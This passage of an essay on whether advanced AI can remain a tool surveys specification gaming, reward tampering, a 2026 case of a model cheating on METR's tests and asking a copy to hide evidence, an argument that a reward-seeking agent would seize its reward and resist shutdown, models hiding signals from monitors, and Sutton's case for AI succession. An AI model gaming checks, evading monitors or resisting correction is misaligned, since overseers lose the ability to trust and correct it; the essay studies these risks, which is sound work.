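| Stanford conversation, 2026 | Yes | Left open | Left open | Recommends that the first systems not be conscious |

All four statements support the idea that AI should serve human purposes, but they don't settle whose. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, covers the resignation of Alex Turner, who says he tried and failed to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons. Mowshowitz adds that Hassabis had sold DeepMind to Google on the condition that nothing like this would happen. An AI system that guided a weapon exactly as its operator wished would still fit every sense of "tool" in the table.

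The statements are much weaker evidence that AI has no goals. Hassabis told the Nobel interviewer that AI can't find the right scientific question, but a system can lack that ability and still pursue a goal very effectively. AlphaZero could not have asked an interesting question about chess, yet it chose every move to win. People gave it that goal, so it's debatable whether the goal is AlphaZero's own.

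### When AI can ask the questions

Hassabis's definition of AGI also undermines the reason he gave in 2024 for calling AI a tool, because a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind could come up with important hypotheses. In the *Daedalus* conversation, he proposed testing for this ability by training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He also asked whether AI could invent a game as elegant as Go, instead of just a new strategy for it.

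He expects such a system soon. Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, a profile published after he changed roles in August 2026, reports that he had recently shortened his forecast for AGI from 3–5 years to 2–3, which would mean AGI by about 2029. But in *Daedalus* he expected human experts to supply the hypotheses for the next decade or so, until about 2036. If both forecasts are right, scientists will keep supplying the hypotheses for about seven years after AI becomes able to.

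They might do so because they want to decide what science is for, or because AI's hypotheses are still worse than the best human ones. Or Hassabis may not have updated one forecast when he changed the other. In a World Economic Forum podcast recorded at Davos in January 2026, he said that the time after AGI would be "uncharted territory".

At Stanford he gave a different reason for calling AI a tool, one that would still apply once AGI exists. He recommended that "we build our first systems as tools, intelligent tools", and added that this was enough of a challenge because it would already be AGI. Here a system is a tool because its designers chose to make it one, whereas in the Nobel interview it was a tool because it couldn't do the scientist's job. If a system can do nothing without a person's question, its designers hardly need to do anything to keep it a tool, but they would have to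 design an AGI that could set its own questions so that people still choose them.

### Conscious machines as a separate decision

Hassabis made the Stanford remark while answering a student who asked what he didn't want AI to touch. He suggested taking more time over consciousness. People should first build intelligent tools, he said, then use them alongside neuroscience and philosophy to define consciousness more rigorously and test systems against that definition. Society could then decide whether to cross what he called a "second Rubicon" and make entities that at least seem conscious.

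This is his clearest statement on moral status. He says the first AGI shouldn't be a moral patient, but he doesn't claim that AI could never be one. He thinks any later change should be a deliberate choice. He feels that current systems aren't conscious, though he acknowledged that others disagree.

The plan relies on his belief that intelligence and consciousness can be separated. That may be right, but he offered little argument for it at Stanford. The order of the steps is also a problem, because if a rigorous definition of consciousness comes only after the first intelligent tools, their developers will have no reliable way to check that those tools aren't conscious. They could avoid making systems that seem conscious, for example by training a chatbot not to talk about its feelings, but that might change what it writes without changing whether it feels anything.

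A lack of consciousness also wouldn't keep a system under control. A computer worm is presumably not conscious, but that doesn't make it easier to stop.

### Keeping control of agents

Hassabis doesn't think that control comes automatically. According to El Universal's *El optimismo cauteloso de Hassabis*, he posted his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on X on July 14, 2026. In it he warned that people will need strong safeguards to "maintain control of increasingly agentic, recursively self-improving systems". He also compared AGI to the discovery of electricity or fire and wrote that people had found a way "to make sand think". The comparison to fire suits his warning better than one to a telescope would, because fire is useful but spreads if nobody contains it.

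The essay proposed a US standards body to test the most advanced models. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* reports that developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and the risks of agents, such as attempts to bypass safety guardrails. The body would update the tests every three months. It could coordinate a slowdown in development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*.

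Mowshowitz quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Soares was disappointed that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once a model turns out to be dangerous. A slowdown would be part of a plan, since it would give researchers time to find a remedy before anyone built something more capable. But a slowdown alone would not restore a developer's control over an agent that had escaped it.

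In October, Hassabis told a summit in Dublin that the year's hacking incidents involving AI agents were "early warning shots". He said larger ones could follow within a year or two if security didn't catch up, although he thought current systems weren't yet powerful enough to do major damage (The News International, *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'*, 2026). He had earlier told an Axios summit in San Francisco that the probability of an AI catastrophe was "non-zero" and deserved very serious thought.

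These warnings are consistent with calling AI a tool if "under human control" describes what Hassabis wants, not what he thinks developers have already achieved. The telescope comparison obscures this difference, because astronomers never have to worry that a telescope will work around restrictions.

Other writing on the DeepMind Institute's website makes the same assumption as his warnings. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue there that developers should keep AI models' written reasoning readable so that people can monitor it for scheming and deception. Bratton and colleagues, who include Manyika, write that people must learn to "live within a complex network of AI agents and people". Manyika therefore has his name on both an article that calls AI the ultimate tool and one in which people live among AI agents. The two descriptions can be compatible, since people also live within economies that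 they try to direct, but they direct an economy less precisely than an astronomer points a telescope.

### Sutton on succession

Sutton, who co-wrote "Reward is enough" and the 2025 chapter on experience, doesn't expect the most intelligent machines to remain tools and doesn't think people should insist that they do. In *AI Succession*, a talk he recorded for the 2023 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, he argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and not fear it. He asked why anyone would want to keep greater beings subservient. Neither work argues for succession, and it would be unfair to attribute the view to his co-authors.

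He explained his reasoning near the end of his 2025 interview with Patel. He considers succession inevitable, either to AI or to people whom technology has enhanced, and gave a four-step argument:

1. Humanity has no single government or shared view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to superintelligence.
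4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Even if all four steps are right, they show only that succession will happen, not that it will be good. Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming it. People have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and he would count success as a great achievement of science and the humanities. He also sees the creation of AI as a major transition in the history of the universe. Plants, animals and people reproduce without needing to understand how they work, whereas people design AI systems, which could in turn design others. He thinks people can choose to regard these systems as their offspring and be proud of them.

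Sutton told Patel that he thinks the world is in a pretty bad state, which makes him more open to replacing the present order than someone who is happy with it. Patel accepted the four steps but answered that this depends on the replacement. A Russian in the early twentieth century might have been right that the tsar's government was failing and still have wanted to know what kind of revolution would replace it.

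Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, and that change should be voluntary. But he warned them against feeling entitled because they were here first. He thought it more appropriate for people to pursue goals in their own lives and families than to demand that the whole future go a particular way, since they disagree about which way it should go and would end up in conflict. This position is more modest than the word "succession" suggests, but if the change is inevitable, it's hard to see how it could be voluntary for people who don't want it.

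The fourth step is the weakest. Among people, power depends on wealth, law and organization as well as intelligence, and the most intelligent person in a country rarely runs it. A superintelligent system might never seek power, or its designers might give it no way to get any. Hassabis's hope for "intelligent tools" depends on something like this being possible, and the step rests on an unsupported assumption that it won't last.

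Hassabis is much closer to Sutton on the first step. At Stanford he described AI companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer that spends more time on safety falls behind one that doesn't, and he also saw a race between countries. The same pressures threaten his plan for consciousness, because a single company could build conscious-seeming machines before society had decided anything. Hassabis concludes that governments urgently need to change the incentives, while Sutton treats the lack of agreement as permanent and asks people to get used to its consequences.

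## What goes wrong when agents maximize reward, and can it be corrected?

An agent is harder to control when it doesn't learn the goal its designer had in mind, and researchers at Google DeepMind have studied three ways this can happen. In specification gaming, the agent earns a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. In reward tampering, it interferes with whatever produces the reward. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is right, but the agent learns a different goal that happened to earn the same reward in training.

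### Earning the reward without doing the job

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind described many cases in *Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity* (2020). In one, the designers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face. The arm flipped the red brick over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the bricks. In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, an agent found it could score more by circling and hitting the same targets than by finishing the race.

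These failures are easy to see, so the designer can change the reward and train the agent again. This gets harder in open-ended tasks such as conversation, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper. For example, a language model that learns from people's ratings may start telling users what they want to hear, and the users may not notice. Using a separate reward for each objective, as Vamplew and colleagues recommend, doesn't remove the problem, because an agent can game each reward.

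### Tampering with the reward

Suppose a cleaning robot gets its reward from a dirt sensor. The robot could edit the software that turns the sensor's readings into a reward, or cover the sensor. Tom Everitt and colleagues, also at DeepMind, distinguished these two kinds of tampering in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Tampering is a separate problem from designing a good reward, because even a perfect dirt sensor is useless once the robot has covered it.

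Everitt and colleagues considered an agent that uses its current reward function to judge its future. Such an agent gains nothing from rewriting the function to give the maximum reward for a dirty floor, because the current function scores a dirty floor low. But the agent may then have a reason to stop people from correcting the function, since a correction would lead it to do things that the current function scores low.

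### Learning a different goal

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, describes an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in a certain order in a simulated world. During training, it was accompanied by an expert that visited them in the correct order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that visited them in a wrong order. The agent followed the bot and kept incurring penalties, even though it could observe them. It had learned to follow whoever accompanied it, which in training had earned as much reward as knowing the order.

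Byrnes connects this failure with the value function. A reward arrives only after the agent has acted, so a planning agent has to compare plans using its own estimates of the reward. Training makes those estimates match the reward in familiar situations, but they may be wrong in new ones, and an inventive agent's plans often lead to new situations. The reward corrects a wrong estimate only after the agent has acted on it, which is too late if the plan was to copy the agent to another computer.

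Byrnes's clearest examples are of people. Many avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though it would feel good. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, and so change their own reward to fit what they value. This is sensible for the person, but a developer would have trouble predicting what an agent would do if it changed its reward function in the same way.

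### Cheating on tests in 2026

Specification gaming has become common enough to interfere with measuring leading models. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

The model cheated on some tasks by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task ruled out. On one task, its intermediate submissions included code that exposed information about hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

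| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, and the highest estimate is far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably.

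METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. It thinks prompts and the wording of tasks also affect the rate, so the model's training may not be the only cause. OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI had to approve its report, but METR says this review didn't change its conclusions.

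METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so open, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more if future models seemed much better behaved, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected cheating is therefore hard to interpret without other evidence.

A Gemini model also entered outside companies' systems during a test in 2026, but the incident alone doesn't show that the model was pursuing reward.

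### Would an advanced agent seize its reward?

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably take control of its reward, with catastrophic results. Like Hutter's AIXI, the agent they imagine considers different explanations of its experience and plans its actions to maximize future reward.

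In the paper's main example, a box displays a number from 0 to 1 that indicates how well the world is going. A camera reads the number, and a computer gives it to the agent as a reward. The agent's experience is consistent with its reward being either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The agent can find out which is right by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

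The agent loses little by trying this. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6 and the agent loses one step's reward while making the card. If the camera determines the reward, the card raises it by 0.4 in each later step, or 400 over the next thousand steps. Even if the agent thinks there is only a 1% chance that the camera determines the reward, the expected gain is 4, compared with a loss of 0.6.

If the card works, the agent has a reason to prevent anyone from removing it. It can always use more energy and materials to make interference slightly less likely, but people need those resources too, for example to grow food. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne conclude that a powerful enough agent would end up in conflict with people and win. The argument makes roughly these assumptions:

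1. The agent can form hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people can.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
3. It has no strong built-in preference for the explanation its designers intended.
4. An experiment to separate the two explanations costs little.
5. An agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably find a way to control its reward, unless theory rules this out.
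6. An advanced agent can probably beat less capable opponents if it is possible to win.

The argument is strongest for an agent that plans far ahead and has many ways to affect the world. An isolated agent, or one that considers only the near future, would have less opportunity or reason to take over. The argument also assumes the agent is trying to find out what determines its reward so that it can get more.

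### Does an agent trained by reward want reward?

Alex Turner, who later worked at Google DeepMind, disputed the idea that agents trained with reward will aim to maximize it in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argued that reward changes an agent during training by strengthening the computations that led to it. The agent needn't have reward as a goal, or even represent it.

Suppose somebody presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at those moments, so training strengthens its responses to them. The robot may later learn that the button produces reward, but it won't necessarily try to press the button, because training has never strengthened that action. A robot that wants rubbish in bins might even avoid pressing the button, because reinforcing that action would make it collect less rubbish in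 future.

Turner's reply applies more to some agents than to others. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote answers, and a training program used the rewards to adjust its weights, so the model did not need to predict reward. MuZero explicitly predicted rewards and chose its moves by searching for a high return. Silver and Sutton want a world model that also predicts reward, which brings their agents closer to the one that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne describe. Even then, an agent might learn to predict reward from the rubbish rather than from the button.

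Turner's reply doesn't show that agents are safe either, since an agent that doesn't pursue reward may still have a bad goal. The agent that followed the wrong bot past the spheres went wrong because it wasn't trying to get reward.

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating gives some support to both sides. METR was testing the model rather than training it, so a high score brought no reward. The cheating therefore looks more like a tendency from earlier training, as Turner would explain it, than an attempt to obtain reward. But the model tended to find out how a test works and exploit it, which is much closer to holding up a card in front of the camera than to collecting rubbish.

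Paul Christiano (2026) gives more weight to the danger in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. According to the introduction to his lectures, he thinks current training produces models that want high scores, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. His main example is the Hugging Face hack, in which agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation. He thinks the hack unfolded almost as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents didn't see people as obstacles or try to gain complete control.

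Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, doubts that today's incidents reflect coherent long-term scheming, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*. He and Christiano could both be right about present systems, because a model can pursue a high score on one task without having a long-term plan.

### Could learning from experience make agents safer?

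Silver and Sutton accept that learning from experience will increase some risks. An agent that acts on its own for months gives people fewer opportunities to intervene, and one that moves away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. But they also claim three safety benefits: the agent can adapt when its surroundings change, people can correct its reward, and physical experiments will limit how fast it improves.

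The argument for adaptation is that a fixed system can become unsuitable when the world changes. An agent that keeps learning could work around broken hardware or adjust to a pandemic. It could also notice that its behaviour was upsetting people and stop. This would be useful, but an agent can notice distress without caring about it. Byrnes compares this to watching someone queue for ice cream. You learn how to get ice cream, but you have a reason to join the queue only if you already want some.

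The agent's reward could include a penalty for signs of distress. Byrnes objects that the agent might then earn more reward by suppressing those signs, for example by forcing people to look happy. An agent that can work around faulty hardware may also be able to work around a restriction on its behaviour, so adaptation helps only if the agent has a suitable goal.

Silver and Sutton argue that an agent's reward can be corrected if users' feedback adjusts it. They use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a system that makes as many paperclips as possible. They argue that people would become concerned, and that their feedback would change the reward before the system used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to setting goals for other people and revising those goals when somebody games them. They add that this approach doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

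Byrnes agrees that developers can correct today's agents this way. They train an agent, look at what it does, change the reward or the environment if necessary, and try again. He expects this to work for a good while and then fail badly, because an agent that plans well enough will treat a likely correction as an obstacle. It might behave well until it has copied itself somewhere its developers can't reach. He also thinks choosing among many possible rewards doesn't help if maximizing any of them would be dangerous. For example, a fitness agent could force its user to exercise, and a Spanish-tutoring agent could bribe the examiner.

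His argument is persuasive for agents that can foresee correction and have both a reason and the ability to resist it. It doesn't show when agents will meet those conditions, or that every reward in the set would lead them to do so. For a fitness assistant that can only make suggestions, harm would usually be gradual and visible, and feedback could correct it. But Silver and Sutton want agents that act in the world for years, so their correction method also has to work on much more capable systems. Silver didn't claim to have the answers when he discussed the idea on Google DeepMind's podcast, in a passage Byrnes quotes.

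Byrnes goes further and expects such agents to be callous by default, with any kindness a pretence. He doesn't say this of today's language models, which get most of their tendencies from human text. An agent that learned nearly everything from reward would have no such starting point, and nobody knows how to write a reward function that reproduces human compassion. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) predicts that these problems will return because developers write reward functions in code, not ordinary language. He argues that adding a learned component to the reward function, such as a language model that understands ordinary language, would only change the form that specification gaming takes.

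Byrnes bases his prediction about callousness on how the algorithms work, and nobody has yet built the agents needed to test it. The prediction also applies less directly to Google DeepMind's present programme, which starts with foundation models. Byrnes thinks a reward function that would produce a capable and compassionate agent probably exists, although he hasn't found one.

The third claimed benefit is that physical experience is slow. A new drug needs trials, which take time however capable the AI that designed it. Silver and Sutton say that this "may provide a natural brake" on AI self-improvement. This holds for medicine, but a system that improves AI can do much of its work by writing and running code, so the brake is weakest in software, where agents already have the most freedom to act.

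### MONA: planning through an overseer's judgement

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) is a more specific remedy for specification gaming, but only for the kind that takes more than one step. It trains an agent to consider only the reward for its present action, and part of that reward is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later.

Suppose a model has to write tests for a program and then the program itself. It gets one reward for correct tests and another for the share of its own tests that the program passes. With made-up numbers, its choice might look like this.

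| Strategy | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Write trivial tests | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the later reward into account when it trains the model to write tests, so it favours trivial ones. At step t, it favours the action that maximizes

$$r_t + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-t}r_j\right]$$

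where r is the reward, γ is the discount and T is the last step. MONA replaces this with

$$r_t^I + r_t^A$$

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. In the example, trivial and thorough tests both earn 0.9, so the model no longer gains anything by making its later work easier. If the overseer also approves of thoroughness, thorough tests earn more.

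This is the same as setting the discount to zero and adding the overseer's approval to the reward. The agent can still learn a long plan, since the overseer can approve of an early step whose benefit comes much later. But the agent learns that step because the overseer expected it to help, not because it led to reward later.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its present state, reward and approval, but not those of later steps. An ordinary agent has an incentive to influence both. A MONA agent may therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about its present action, but not by preparing to mislead the overseer later.

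### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues first tried the programming task with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. They told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at such problems to improve much, and they acknowledge that this may have affected the training. The reward for tests depended on their correctness but not their thoroughness. Across ten training runs with each method, models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote simple tests and earned high rewards, but their programs did poorly on separate, high-quality tests. Models trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs.

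In the second experiment, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided using only the new text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, but the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent scored higher than should have been possible without using nationality, yet it hardly ever triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through its tone. For example, it wrote that a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113 had a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers made the same teacher English, it wrote that she had very little disposable income. Changing applicants' nationalities greatly reduced this agent's score but hardly affected that of the MONA agent, which did about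 as well as possible without using nationality.

The monitor may not have caused the model to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty and rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still used tone instead. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The experiment still shows that a model can learn to pass on hidden information for reward, but it is weaker evidence that monitoring causes this.

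The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole. It earned 1 point per block and lost 0.01 at each step. A camera ended the game when it detected a block going in, but the agent could block the camera's view and push in two. For example, the agent would earn 0.90 for pushing in one block in 10 steps, but 1.70 for blocking the camera and pushing in two in 30 steps. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent did not. However, the approval used to train the MONA agent came from a policy that already behaved as intended, sometimes with added errors, so the researchers had supplied the foresight that a real overseer would need.

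### What MONA costs

MONA stopped working when Farquhar and colleagues let approval depend on observed results. In the loan task, they had a fixed copy of the model decide on each rewritten application and used the outcome as approval for the rewriting. The agent learned to use tone to influence the copy, and nationality affected the decisions again. The overseer therefore has to base approval on expected rather than observed results.

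Silver and Sutton want to get away from this human prejudgement, whereas MONA uses its limits as protection. Farquhar and colleagues accept that AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, since people didn't see the move's merit in advance. They argue that a MONA agent could still outperform people, but almost by definition it will earn less measured reward than an ordinary agent.

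In the programming task, the lost reward came from cheating, so losing it was an improvement. In Go, where the reward is exact, less reward would mean losing games. The experiments don't show how much useful ability an agent would lose under MONA in a large, realistic task. Farquhar and colleagues also describe a compromise that lets an agent plan a few steps ahead. In the grid, longer planning tended to improve performance but also made the agent more likely to block the camera.

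MONA can't prevent specification gaming that happens within a single step. For example, a model could write a program that recognizes each test and returns a stored answer, or it could flatter a user. Designers therefore have to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge, which may severely restrict a very capable agent. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems and suggest better monitoring first. Byrnes considers the method too limiting and agrees with Silver and Sutton that AGI will probably need long-term goals.

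### Keeping the reasoning readable

An overseer can judge a model's action better after reading its chain of thought, the intermediate steps the model writes out before acting. In their DeepMind Institute essay *The case for reasoning transparency* (2026), Shah, who was also the senior author of *MONA*, and Dragan argue that developers must strive to keep this reasoning visible. That goal conflicts with Silver and Sutton's hope that agents will find more efficient ways to think than in human language.

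Shah, Dragan and Legg, with many others, also co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which describes readable reasoning as a new but fragile opportunity for safety. According to Crouse (2025), in *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box*, the paper leaves open whether models write out their reasoning because they need to or only because they tend to. A monitor has a good chance of seeing a complicated plan if the model can't make the plan without writing it down, but if writing is only a habit, further training might remove it.

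The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wants developers to test how readable and faithful their models' reasoning is and publish the results. It regards monitoring as one of several layers of protection. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, asks companies to disclose how much unwritten reasoning their model designs allow. It proposes a measure called opaque serial depth, which it credits to Google DeepMind.

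Readable reasoning can still be misleading. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes tests in which models invented false justifications or left out hints that had changed their answers. In the loan experiment, every sentence was readable, but the text carried a hidden signal. Schoen calls monitoring necessary but not sufficient, and notes that written reasoning is shrinking as models learn to do more without writing it out.

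Using the monitor's findings as a training signal could make the problem worse, because a model penalized for writing down a plan to cheat may learn to leave out the plan and cheat anyway. METR counts OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought as a good safety practice for this reason. Developers who find a plan to cheat therefore need to fix the task or reward that encouraged it.

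## Can a reward-maximizing autonomous agent be a tool?

MONA and readable reasoning are ways to supervise a system that acts. An older proposal, "tool AI", is to build advanced AI that gives advice and leaves the acting to people. Writers on AI safety have argued about it since the early 2010s, and their arguments help settle whether the agents Silver and Sutton describe could be tools.

### Advice without action

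Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out the idea in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the relevant part. His example was Google Maps, which scores several possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

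Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two programs with the same first step. Each calculates which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then displays that action, its likely effects and the alternatives, whereas the agent carries the action out. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows, they can always have the program display the action instead of carrying it out. Karnofsky thought they could do this with nearly all modern software.

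A program can be a powerful reward maximizer and still only give advice. For example, AlphaZero's search counts how often it visits each move, and a separate instruction then plays one of the moves. Someone who wanted advice could display the counts instead of having the program play a move.

Karnofsky answered three objections. He said that a tool that needed more data could recommend how to collect it, and that people who wanted a tool to improve itself could run the process for a set number of rounds and get a new tool at the end. The third objection was that somebody would build agents anyway, to get ahead of rivals. Karnofsky replied that this called for security measures against reckless people. That may be right, but it is a large concession, because a small change to the program turns his tool into an agent.

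### What the display has to do

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, accepted that a planning system of this kind might turn out to be the best approach. But he thought the phrase "display the plan" hid most of the difficulty.

A program can't check every possible action on a hard problem, so it has to use shortcuts, and these influence the answer as much as the goal does. Yudkowsky's example was Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. To beat people at problems like this, a system would have to do original research and write its own programs, so the calculation step would already contain something very powerful.

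Displaying a recommendation so that people can understand and check it is also difficult. Deep Blue's full reason for recommending a move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a system proposes a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, doctors can't confirm by reasoning that the protein will fold as predicted. Designers could reward the system for making people understand, but then it would choose its words for their effect on the listener. In one reader's example of how this could go wrong, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system replies that he will certainly die soon. He despairs and ends his life, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

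In the comments, Karnofsky applied his idea to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical reward maximizer. A program would calculate AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, but contain no code for carrying it out. People would adjust the goal until the policy looked safe, and only then act on it by other means.

Yudkowsky replied that AIXI couldn't be used this way. Nothing in the programs AIXI uses to predict its observations has to correspond to anything a person would recognize. The printed policy would be a list of bare outputs, and still a policy for getting the reward signal, because AIXI can't represent a goal about the world outside its observations.

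Taking away a reward maximizer's ability to act doesn't automatically make it a useful adviser, though building a useful one may still be possible. Karnofsky pointed out that Google Maps does calculations he couldn't follow but presents a route he could judge. That works because a bad route delays the driver by only a few minutes and soon becomes obvious, whereas a bad plan for an economy might not become obvious until people had carried it out.

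Yudkowsky also listed Hassabis among the leading builders of AGI who did not see tool AI as the obvious answer. DeepMind was then developing agents that played Atari games by themselves. So when Hassabis later called AI a tool, he probably didn't mean the tool AI that Karnofsky had proposed.

### The pressure to remove the person

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will displace tools even if tools are safer. His first reason is economic. People would rather be driven somewhere, for example, than get excellent directions and have to drive themselves.

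A person who approves every action also limits how fast the system can work. Suppose trading software takes one second to choose a trade and a person takes one second to approve it. If the software becomes ten times faster, each trade takes 1.1 seconds instead of 2, so the pair is only about 1.8 times as fast. No improvement in the software can make the pair more than twice as fast. Without the person, the faster software would take 0.1 seconds per trade, and a competitor might accept some extra risk for that speed.

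The person may also stop being useful. Their approval can still be formally required long after they have lost the ability to judge what they are approving. In "advanced chess", for example, people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the players mostly picked among the programs' suggestions. By around 2007, Gwern writes, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

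Gwern's second reason is that acting helps a system learn. A large collection of random robot arm movements would contain hardly any successful grips, so a program that only studied them would learn little about gripping. A robot that tries its best idea, sees the result and tries again can make progress. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then became superhuman through self-play. Gwern also gives a proof that the best agent must be at least as capable as the best tool, since an agent can restrict itself to answering questions.

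The proof concerns performance, not safety, and assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to do nothing. Events since then have supported Gwern's economic argument better than his argument about learning. Language models acquired very broad abilities mainly by predicting a fixed collection of text, without acting on anything. But developers then trained them with reinforcement learning and let them operate computers. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says this happened because users want agents and there is money in supplying them.

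A tool can become an agent by giving good advice. According to *Tools want to become agents* (2014), the best plan for reaching a goal uses the most effective resources the tool's owner has, and the AI is one of them. So the tool might honestly recommend that its owner let it run the project. The owner could refuse, but would find that harder if all the tool's earlier advice had been good.

### Agents with limited jobs

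In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) accepts that some AI systems will be agents but denies that they need open-ended goals. He expects general AI to take the form of a comprehensive range of services, including the development of new services. Each service would do a job limited in scope and duration.

Drexler's main example is translation. A superb translation system might draw on psychology, history and chemistry, but its task ends when it has translated the text. Collecting money or preventing its own shutdown would waste resources that it could use for the translation. Drexler argues that this remains true however intelligent the system is.

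The longer a reward-maximizing agent has left to run, the more it can gain by preventing a shutdown. Suppose an agent earns one point a day, will run for another five years and plans to maximize its total, which would be about 1,825 points. If it can reduce the chance of someone switching it off tomorrow by one percentage point, it gains about 18 points on average, so it would give up two weeks' reward to do so. An agent whose job ends tonight gains nothing by preventing a shutdown tomorrow.

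Drexler also objects to treating every product of reinforcement learning as something that seeks reward. He distinguishes the developers, the training system and the trained agent. The training system gives rewards to improve the agent, and it runs agents that collect them only because training requires it. For example, when DeepMind trained agents on several Atari games at once, researchers had to keep adjusting the scores so that each game provided a useful training signal, rather than adding them up as if they measured one valuable thing. Drexler's objection is close to Turner's argument that reward shapes an agent without necessarily becoming its goal.

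An agent can be dangerous even when a person gives it a simple goal. Drexler imagines a system trained by reinforcement learning, with full internet access and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might bet that a company's shares will fall, then manipulate the news or crash a power grid. He also recalls Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, remarking that even the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning all available resources into chess-playing machinery. The limits on a job therefore have to cover the agent's methods as well as its goal.

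Recent systems show that setting such limits is not enough. *Aren't AIs just tools?* cites OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test. The model had a short, defined task but used a method outside the task's limits. Drexler's argument gives a good reason to expect less trouble from limited tasks if something enforces the limits.

### When advice depends on its results

Drexler distinguishes two ways to reward an agent that only gives advice. Designers can reward it for what happens after it gives its advice, or for how well its proposal would work if people accepted it.

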